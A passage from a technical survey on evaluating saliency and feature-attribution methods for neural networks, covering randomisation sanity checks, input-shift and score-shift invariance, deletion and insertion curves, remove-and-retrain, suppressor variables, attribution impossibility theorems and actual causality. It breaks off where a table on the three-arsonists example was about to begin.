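Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to remove the parts of a map that come from the picture itself. They noticed that for an image of a 3, the gradient-times-input maps for "5" and "7" also showed a clear 3. Their method computes a map for every label and compares the scores at each pixel. A positive score stays on the chosen label's map only if no other label gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score stays only if no other label gives it a lower one. All other scores become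 zero.

Gupta and Arora treat a pixel's score as a vote for a label, which requires the votes to add up to the label's class score S. They do so exactly in ReLU networks without biases. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive λ multiplies the class score by λ, so S(λx) = λS(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives Σ xi · ∂S/∂xi = S(x), where each term xi · ∂S/∂xi is a vote. For VGG-19, which has biases, Gupta and Arora found an approximately linear relation between the sum of the votes and the class score on a randomly chosen image.

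If the weights are random, every label is equally likely to have the highest score for a pixel. With k labels, the chosen label therefore has the highest score at only about one pixel in k, or one in 1,000 for ImageNet. When Gupta and Arora randomised any layer of VGG-19, the map became almost blank.

This passes the weight test, but it also changes what the map describes. Suppose a pixel scores 0.4 for "3" and 0.5 for "8". The map for "3" leaves the pixel blank, even though it raises the score for "3". If the pixel scored 0.51 for "3", the map would show the full 0.51, although its lead over "8" would be only 0.01. Because the competition blanks nearly any set of random scores, passing the weight test is weak evidence that the pixels left on a trained network's map are the right ones.

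### Whether the tests measure the method

A saliency method can depend on the model and still produce similar maps for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and so might a correct map for a random network, which also responds to the ink. The task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld propose repeating the comparison on different tasks.

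They built tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to recognise whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 per cent accuracy. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso, with about 77 per cent accuracy. In their example maps for the tasks with several objects, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, while the maps for random networks did not single it out.

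Guided backpropagation therefore responds to the model in some cases, and the 2018 description of it as independent of the model was too strong. But its maps of ordinary photographs, which are what people mostly use it on, barely change when the weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model, but they worry that this requirement is too weak to help people choose between methods, since both methods they tested meet it on suitable tasks.

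*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict in the evidence. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomize the network's weights, yet they beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding regions that lower the network's output when blurred. Some of the researchers had a stake in the answer because they had helped develop LRP, but their objections to the tests can be checked independently.

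One objection is that noisy maps get the best results. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in corresponding patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.0009. If the covariance is 0.03, the factor is about 0.60. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor falls to about 0.009. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that returned fresh random noise each time would do extremely well. Plain gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may explain part of their success in the test.

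Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should change only a limited amount when the upper layers are randomised. Suppose the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so its score should be zero before and after randomisation. Strong activations in φ also tend to keep a large influence. If one of two equally large groups of units has activations at least ten times those of the other, their formula gives a probability of about 3 per cent that the weaker group contributes as much as the stronger one under random weights. In an experiment with VGG-16, they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. The LRP maps still marked a face, a hat and the outline of a fish, and left a lake surface and grass unmarked.

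A ResNet can change even less, because its skip connections carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

These arguments are good reasons not to treat the similarity score as a ranking, and Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to check whether randomisation has any effect. The arguments are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation. The cascading test ends with random weights in every layer. At that point no learned φ remains to keep the map stable, yet Adebayo and colleagues still found that it barely changed.

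The randomisation tests have nevertheless become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight test among current measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the cascading version on a new type of image network, using absolute values for the rank correlation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. In the one-at-a-time test, the correlation with the original map is about 0.1 for each of the first three layers and 0.92 for the fourth. The 0.92 could mean that the method is insensitive to a change in the model, or that the model's output hardly changed. Telling which requires checking the output.

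Hedström and colleagues have proposed a revision that, according to *REPEAT* (2024), measures how much more complex the explanations become when the trained network is replaced with a fully random one, rather than comparing pairs of maps. A method that returned noise for both networks would show no increase, so it should no longer get a good result. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) extends both of the 2018 tests to methods that attach an uncertainty to each score. This uncertainty is expected to be higher for a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels.

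### Adding a constant to every input

A map can also fail by changing when the model's behaviour stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrate this with a change in how the input encodes a picture. They add a constant vector m to every input and adjust the bias of each unit in the first layer to compensate. If a unit originally computes w·x + b, the new bias is b − w·m, and the unit's value for the shifted input is

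w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Every later layer receives the same values as before, so the two networks give the same output for corresponding inputs. Their gradients are equal as well.

For the both-inputs model g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), subtracting 1 from each input turns (1,1) into (0,0), and the equivalent model for the shifted inputs is max(0, x1 + x2 + 1). The output is still 1 and the gradient is still (1,1), but gradient times input changes from (1,1) to (0,0) because the inputs are now zero.

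Kindermans and colleagues used a network with three layers of 1,024 units that classified MNIST digits with 98.3 per cent accuracy. They encoded the images in two ways, one with black as 0 and white as 1, and the other with black as −1 and white as 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both encodings, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both when the baseline was a black image in each encoding, because black shifts by the same amount as the digits.

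They then shifted the pixel values in a checkerboard pattern, so that different pixels changed by different amounts. Setting every pixel to the lowest value in the data no longer produced a baseline that matched the original black image, and the checkerboard appeared in the saliency map. They planned to use another shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method must satisfy input invariance, meaning that its maps respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. For integrated gradients, this seems to constrain the user's choice of baseline more than the method itself. If the baseline shifts by the same m as the input, the difference between them stays the same, and so do all the scores. For g, the baseline (0,0) becomes (−1,−1), and each input still scores 0.5. Keeping the baseline at zero after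 the shift compares the input with a different picture, just as zero means different temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The experiment also shows why one test isn't enough, since guided backpropagation passes this one.

### Adding the same function to every class score

The plain gradient passes the input-shift test and the randomisation tests, but it is vulnerable to a change at the other end of the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function h(x) to every class score. The new scores are S(k) + h(x), and the probability of class c becomes

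exp(S(c) + h) / Σ exp(S(k) + h) = exp(h)·exp(S(c)) / (exp(h)·Σ exp(S(k))) = P(c).

The factor exp(h) cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of the class score changes from ∇S(c) to ∇S(c) + ∇h. Since h can be any function with a gradient, one can make the saliency map look like almost anything without changing any prediction.

For example, let a classifier with two inputs have the cat score 2x1 and the dog score x2, and add h = 5x2 − 2x1 to both. At the input (1,1), the two versions compare as follows:

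| | Original scores | After adding h |
|---|---|---|
| Cat score | 2x1 = 2 | 5x2 = 5 |
| Dog score | x2 = 1 | 6x2 − 2x1 = 4 |
| Probability of "cat" | 73% | 73% |
| Gradient of the cat score | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of the cat probability | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |

The original map highlights only x1 and the new one only x2. Each gradient is correct for its own cat score, but the classifier's answer depends on the difference between the class scores, 2x1 − x2, which is the same in both versions. In experiments, other researchers have also altered trained networks so that the maps change while the predictions stay nearly the same.

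Taking the gradient of the probability avoids the problem. By the chain rule,

∇P(c) = P(c) · (∇S(c) − Σ P(k)·∇S(k)).

Adding ∇h to every score gradient adds ∇h to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, also adds ∇h to the sum being subtracted, so the two cancel. The gradient of the usual loss, −log P(c), is unchanged for the same reason. The gradient of the difference between two class scores is also unchanged, and is (2, −1) in both versions of the example.

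Probability gradients also have weaknesses. They shrink towards zero as the probability approaches 1, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then dominate the loss gradient. Adding a tiny, rapid fluctuation, like the one in the SmoothGrad example, can also change the loss gradient a great deal while barely changing the loss. This defect is milder than the one in score gradients, where adding h changes the gradient without changing the loss at all.

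The choice between scores and probabilities remains unsettled. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could yield networks with the same outputs and probability gradients but very different score gradients. Yet *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that gradient methods locate the relevant region better when applied to scores rather than probabilities.

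If score gradients can take almost any form, why do those of ordinary networks so often follow the object in the picture? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also contain an implicit model of the data. exp(S(c)) can be read as proportional to how probable an image is among images of class c. The gradient of the score then shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class, which may not be what led the classifier to choose that class over another.

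They tested this idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training two networks to model the images better and one to model them worse. The standard network was 78.0 per cent accurate. Training for a closer match to the data reduced accuracy to 72.2 per cent, and penalising large gradients, which had a similar effect on the implicit model, reduced it to 76.6 per cent. The researchers then replaced the lowest-saliency pixels with the image's average colour and counted how many images the networks still classified correctly. Maps from the two networks with better implicit models best identified the pixels that didn't matter, and maps from the network with the worse implicit model did worst.

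Some of that advantage may have arisen because the networks tolerate altered images better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used the maps from all the networks to choose which pixels to replace in images for the standard network. The maps from the two better-matched networks again did best, predicting the standard network's behaviour better than its own gradient did.

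## Do highlighted inputs predict what the model does?

Srinivas and Fleuret judged saliency maps by replacing the lowest-scoring pixels and checking how the network responded. Such tests compare a map with the model's behaviour. Randomising a network's weights can show that a map depends on the model, but not that it highlights the right inputs. Satisfying the proposed axioms doesn't show this either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that a map that gives every pixel the same score satisfies several of them but is useless.

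### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes parts of an input one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and replaces each with a neutral value such as grey. After each removal, the tester runs the model and records the probability of the original class. If the map found the parts the model needs, the probability falls quickly. The insertion test starts from an entirely grey picture and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so the probability should rise quickly. Testers usually summarize each test by the average height of its probability curve, also called the area under the curve. A good map has a low deletion average and a high insertion average.

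Suppose we divide a photograph of a cat into four regions. Map A ranks them as ears, face, body and background, and map B ranks them in the opposite order. The curves might look like this:

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Map B, deletion | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
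| Map B, insertion | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

Removing regions in one order produces the same pictures as restoring them in the reverse order, so a ranking's deletion curve is the reverse ranking's insertion curve read backwards. Random rankings therefore have equal deletion and insertion averages in the long run, and the insertion average minus the deletion average is a rough measure of how far a map improves on chance.

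Either average alone can mislead, because it also depends on how much the inputs duplicate one another. At the input (1,1), the two inputs have identical roles in both the either-input model f and the both-inputs model g, so no ranking could do better or worse than another. Removing the inputs one by one gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0 for f, and 1, 0 and 0 for g. The deletion average is therefore 0.67 for f, which looks poor, and 0.33 for g, which looks good. The insertion averages are also 0.67 for f and 0.33 for g, so the difference between the insertion and deletion averages is zero for both models.

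Tomsett and colleagues studied how reliable such scores are, using a CIFAR-10 classifier, four saliency methods and an edge detector. They replaced the removed pixels with either the average colour or random colours, and found that details like this can change the scores significantly. They also found that the scores can be statistically unreliable for individual maps, and that different tests did not measure the same underlying property. An average over many images may still be informative about a method, but a single map's score is weak evidence about that map.

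### Inputs unlike the training data

When greying out part of a photograph changes a classifier's output, the cause may be the lost information or just that the classifier was not trained on partly grey pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for classification.

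A text model, by contrast, may stay confident after losing nearly all of a sentence. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with a procedure called input reduction. It scores each word by gradient times input, removes the lowest-scoring word, recalculates the scores, and repeats while the model's answer stays the same. To find shorter inputs, they also let the search remove other low-scoring words.

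One model that answered questions about a paragraph correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A model that answers questions about pictures still replied "yellow" when a question about a flower's colour was cut to "flower?". Across the three tasks, the reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words.

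People couldn't do the same. Reducing the inputs cut their score for overlap with the correct answer from 80.6 to 31.7 on the paragraph questions, and their accuracy from 76.1 to 40.6 per cent on the picture questions. People also had no consistent preference between the reduced inputs and versions from which Feng and colleagues had removed words at random.

The surviving words are usually not the ones that a saliency map of the full sentence highlights. One reason is that the scores apply only to the exact sentence they were computed on. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after one unimportant word was removed. Another reason is that models are overconfident on fragments, because ordinary training doesn't teach them to give fragments low confidence.

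Feng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the models. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" had the lowest score, and the model kept its answer when the name was removed, even though the paragraph also said where another team practised. The low score therefore correctly exposed a fault in the model. Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. After this training, reduced questions about paragraphs averaged 5.0 words, up from 2.3, and accuracy on complete questions hardly changed. But the paragraphs themselves were never reduced, so some of the reductions may show only that the model could guess the answer from the paragraph.

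Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same behaviour in image classifiers. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave confident answers with 95 per cent of the picture masked, even though people could make out nothing in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, border pixels were enough to train and test a classifier, so the dataset must contain usable signals there. But a classifier that can recognise a picture from its border doesn't necessarily rely on the border when it sees the whole picture.

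### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem of unfamiliar inputs with a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map found the informative pixels.

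They applied the test to ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101, using 18 ways of computing the maps and training five new networks for each setting. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages several maps from one of these methods, did worse than a single map from the same method.

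Two related methods did much better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, ordinary SmoothGrad gives it 0 and SmoothGrad-Squared gives it 9. In general,

average of the squares = (average)² + variance,

so both methods keep large fluctuations that ordinary averaging cancels. These fluctuations seem to say more about which pixels carry information than the average does, though they don't show whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

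Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the test, which is that the network tested without the pixels isn't the one that produced the map. They argue that if accuracy falls, the original network very probably used the removed pixels. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or the same information was elsewhere in the picture. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that the test reveals more about whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than about a particular model.

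Removing the highlighted inputs and retraining can give a correct saliency map a bad score, because the new network can learn to use other inputs. A correct map of the network that sorted tanks by the weather would highlight the sky. If we removed the sky from every photograph and retrained, the new network might learn the shapes of the tanks and classify them just as well.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a map can also get a better score by losing information about the model. In its example, each picture has two pixels that are independently 0 or 1, and the label equals the first pixel. The map gives the higher rank to whichever pixel the model treats as important, which is the first pixel half the time and the second half the time. Removing the top pixel therefore leaves the label visible in half the pictures, and a retrained classifier can reach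 75 per cent accuracy. If every map instead ranks the first pixel higher, the maps contain no information about the model, but removing the top pixel always hides the label. The retrained classifier can then only guess, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent and the map gets a better score.

In practice, blurring a saliency map has a similar effect, even though it can't add information about the model. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing half of each picture in a dataset of birds, neither of which used a model. Retrained accuracy was 71 per cent after they removed scattered pixels at random, but 28 per cent after they removed a single random rectangle, because a bird's features are easier to reconstruct from scattered pixels than from a picture with a large hole. They then blurred saliency maps. One kind of blur improved the retraining score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another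 improved it in 74.

This casts doubt on some rankings of methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing up to 70 per cent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images had no effect on the accuracy of a retrained model when the pixels were selected using integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, did much better. The paper's own method matched Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed, so at least part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from the shape of its highlights.

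### A mask for the wrong label

People also often defend a saliency map by showing that the network still gives the same answer when they keep only the highlighted pixels and grey out the rest. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is weaker evidence than it seems. For one picture, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. A mask made for "frog", using only pixels from that picture, raised the average probability of "frog" along the insertion curve to 0.71. The positions of the grey pixels can themselves affect the network's answer.

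The problem exists even in a linear model. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −4 to a score, and the model answers "yes" when the sum is above zero. The sum is 1, so the model answers "yes". The first two inputs alone give 5, which seems to prove "yes", but the third alone gives −4, which seems to prove "no" equally well.

Gupta and colleagues borrow two requirements from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove a false one. (This completeness has nothing to do with attributions that add up to the output.) Let P be the probability the model gives a label on the full picture, and Q the average probability of that label along the insertion curve for the label's own map. Ignoring very small probabilities, the scores are

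logical completeness = min(Q/P, 1) and soundness = min(P/Q, 1).

In one photograph, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With little smoothing, the paper's method reached average probabilities of 0.70 and 0.29. It recovered both labels, so its logical completeness was 1 for each, but its soundness for "desktop computer" was only about 0.4 because 0.29 is more than twice the model's original probability. With more smoothing, the averages were 0.65 and 0.15, and both scores stayed close to 1 for both labels. Smoothing is usually meant to make maps look natural to people, but here it is justified because it makes convincing masks for wrong labels harder to construct.

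Their results on a ten-class part of ImageNet include two maps that use no model at all. The completeness and soundness columns take the worst label for each picture and average over pictures:

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Logical completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
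| Gradient times input | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| iGOS++ | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The random map beats their method on the deletion score alone, and the blob equals it on the insertion score alone. Both comparisons look more sensible when we subtract one average score from the other.

Soundness as defined here is a property of the method, and a method can score well on it without searching for masks that support wrong labels. One competing method computes a mask for the most likely label and returns the same mask for all the others, which gives it a soundness of 0.84. Showing that no good mask exists for a wrong label would require searching hard for one and failing to find it.

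### Planted answers and suppressor variables

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data whose informative inputs they know in advance. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli made pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, in random order. Gradients highlighted both halves in ordinarily trained networks, but mainly the digit in networks trained to resist adversarial changes. The researchers found a similar contrast on real photographs by retraining networks on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels.

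Even with planted data, it can be hard to decide which inputs a map should highlight. Some inputs are unrelated to the label but help a model predict it by letting it cancel noise in other inputs. Statisticians call these suppressor variables. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to them in 2014, in work on models of brain recordings.

Suppose a blood test depends on illness and on the temperature of the room. Let z be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let n be the effect of the temperature, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 3. The blood test gives x1 = z + n, and a thermometer gives x2 = n. The model S = x1 − x2 equals z, so it is always right. For an ill patient with the input (4,3), S is 1. Different calculations then treat the thermometer differently:

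| Calculation | Blood test x1 | Thermometer x2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | Local sensitivity |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 | Contribution, compared with (0, 0) |
| Fixes the answer by itself | No | No | Sufficiency |
| Related to illness by itself | Yes | No | Dependence on facts in the world |

The blood test alone isn't sufficient, because a healthy patient in a warmer room, with x2 = 5, would have the same reading of 4. Retraining after removal also attributes some importance to the thermometer. If temperature effects are normally distributed, the best model without the thermometer is right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the blood test and 100 per cent with both.

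Wilming and colleagues proved in 2023 that most of the popular attribution methods they studied give a suppressor a non-zero score in a two-variable problem of this type. They count this as a failure, and it is one if the reader wants to learn about illness, because a doctor who saw the thermometer highlighted might mistake a warm room for a symptom. But a score of zero would misdescribe the model. An engineer who trusted that score and disconnected the thermometer would make the model's predictions worse.

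The same ambiguity affects an experiment that Hooker and colleagues offer in favour of retraining. They generated data with 16 inputs,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

where the label is whether z is above zero, η is noise shared by all the inputs and ε is separate noise for each. Only the first four entries of the vector a are non-zero, so only four inputs carry information about the label. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, the accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the informative inputs began to go. They conclude that, without retraining, the test wrongly approves the worst possible ranking.

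But the linear model that best fits these data gives an uninformative input i a weight proportional to −d_i·(d·a)/(|d|² + 0.01), which is almost never zero. The model used those inputs to cancel η, so the fast drop correctly reflected its reliance on them. The retrained models correctly showed that the label can be recovered without those inputs.

### What attributions that sum to the output can't reveal

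Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer about a model's behaviour near an input from attributions alone. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether raising her credit score would improve her chances, and a hospital may want to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Their theorem has four conditions:

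- The attributions are complete, meaning that they sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines.
- They are linear. If the model is a sum of functions of one factor each, every factor gets the score its own function would get alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any chosen way near the input and continue in straight pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.
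- Some of the baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Integrated gradients meets the first two conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value. The user's task is to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this factor near here" and "the output falls". She may apply any rule to the attributions, including a random one. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem is

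specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss that ignores the model gives 0.5 + 0.5, so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Suppose there is one factor, with input 0 and baseline 1. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the first model outputs x and the second outputs −x. Beyond 0.1, each continues in a straight line to −0.5 at the baseline. Both models output 0 at the input, so completeness gives the factor a score of 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 in each. If the user's rule rejects the first hypothesis with probability h at a score of 0.5, it does so for both models. Specificity is then at most 1 − h and sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at most 1. With more factors, the others can add nothing to the output, and linearity reduces the problem to one factor.

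The score of 0.5 correctly measures contribution, even given the theorem, because the outputs at the input and the baseline differ by 0.5. The mistake is to treat it as a measure of how the output responds to nearby changes. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that cancer trial eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measured outcome.

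The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient is not complete. In the example, it is 1 for one model and −1 for the other, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can detect sensitivity to small enough changes without error. How small the changes must be depends on the model, since a function can be flat at the input and steep just beyond it. The theorem also doesn't cover linear models, which all these methods describe correctly, or cases where the user knows something about the model besides its attributions.

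To test whether these worst cases occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They checked how well each method predicted whether raising or lowering a factor within 10 per cent of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that factor. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad were sometimes much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests used single pixels, so the result may not apply to larger regions.

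Their alternative is to change the input and run the model. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and we want to know whether changing one factor by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials have a 92 per cent chance of detecting such an effect. For ten pixels together, exceeding 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs, so this approach also soon requires a lot of computation.

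*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for rankings of strongly correlated inputs. If equally good models rely on different inputs, no single full ranking can be faithful to all of them.

### Tests on language models, old and new

Grammar offers a form of planted answer for language models. A verb must agree with its subject, so after "the consultant that loves the parents", a model that continues with a singular verb should have relied on "consultant". Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, counted a map as correct if its highest-scoring noun had the same number as the verb the model chose. To get one score per word, they multiplied the scores for each dimension by the word vector and added them up. On artificial sentences, where a random map would be right half the time, the methods were right in these percentages of cases:

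| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 30.4 | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| QRNN | 51.1 | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| Transformer | 72.3 | 89.5 | 84.9 |

The QRNN is another kind of recurrent network, and the transformer is the design behind today's large language models. All three models are now mainly of historical interest, and Ding and Koehn warn that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The test also depends on the model following the grammar. If the model chose the singular for some other reason, even an accurate saliency map would fail the test.

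More recent tests cover models that answer questions about pictures. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide a picture into regions and search for those that best support an answer. The standard greedy search restores one region at a time, always choosing the one that raises the answer's probability most. Their addition, TRACE, first looks for a good set of a fixed size, since regions may be useful only in combination. The table gives results for POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture:

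| Model | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.765 | 0.774 | −0.01 |
| | IGOS++ | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| | Greedy search | 0.931 | 0.371 | 0.56 |
| | TRACE, then greedy search | 0.935 | 0.367 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.756 | 0.774 | −0.02 |
| | IGOS++ | 0.788 | 0.759 | 0.03 |
| | Greedy search | 0.915 | 0.484 | 0.43 |
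| | TRACE, then greedy search | 0.917 | 0.469 | 0.45 |

LLaVA-CAM produces Grad-CAM-type heat maps. Its deletion averages are slightly higher than its insertion averages of about 0.76, so a random order of regions would probably have done about as well. IGOS++ is hardly better here, although it scored 0.31 by the same measure in Gupta and colleagues' image classification results.

The search methods have a built-in advantage on the insertion test because they choose regions by the same probability that the test measures. The results for ResNet-101, an ordinary image classifier, reflect this. On pictures it classified correctly, starting with TRACE raised the insertion average from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion average from 0.130 to 0.142. The search is also slow, needing about 4,000 runs of the model to rank 64 regions, while a gradient needs one backward pass.

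Gu and colleagues also used the masks to correct models' wrong answers about pictures, by showing each model only the regions that TRACE selected. This corrected 255 of 270 errors for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, compared with 188 and 205 for LLaVA-CAM. The masks clearly affect these models' answers, but the frog mask shows that a search can also find pixels that support a false label. A test of soundness would therefore count how often the same search can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

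## Explanation as necessary and sufficient causes

If a model keeps its answer when only a few regions of a picture are visible, those regions seem sufficient for the answer. But as the frog mask showed, this can mean little unless we specify what the rest of the picture may look like. The definition of explanation in Joseph Halpern's book *Actual Causality* (2016) requires us to specify this. Sufficiency is only one of the definition's conditions, and the resulting explanation is a set of facts, not a score for each input. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the definition to images.

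### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, where each equation gives the value of one variable from the values of others. A context is a full list of the values that come from outside the model. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the context and the equations determine every other value. To find out what would have happened had a variable been different, we replace its equation with the new value, leave the other equations alone and recalculate. This is called an intervention.

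A classifier fits this form. Each pixel is a variable whose value comes from outside the model, so a context amounts to an image. The output is another variable, and the classifier is its equation. Greying out a patch and rerunning the network is an intervention that requires no knowledge of the network's inner layers.

### Actual causes

Halpern calls a set of facts an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if it meets three conditions:

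- **Truth:** the facts and the outcome both hold in that context.
- **Dependence:** if the variables in the set had certain other values, the outcome would not have happened. In checking this, we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
- **Minimality:** no smaller part of the set meets the dependence condition.

Holding other facts fixed solves a well-known problem. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so the simple test of removing her throw fails to identify it as a cause. But if we remove her throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is an actual cause.

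### The three arsonists

An actual cause need not be enough to produce the outcome in other circumstances. Halpern therefore defines a sufficient cause as well, which Chockler and Halpern illustrate with three arsonists in a dry forest. The table shows their three contexts and a fourth that the example turns out to need:

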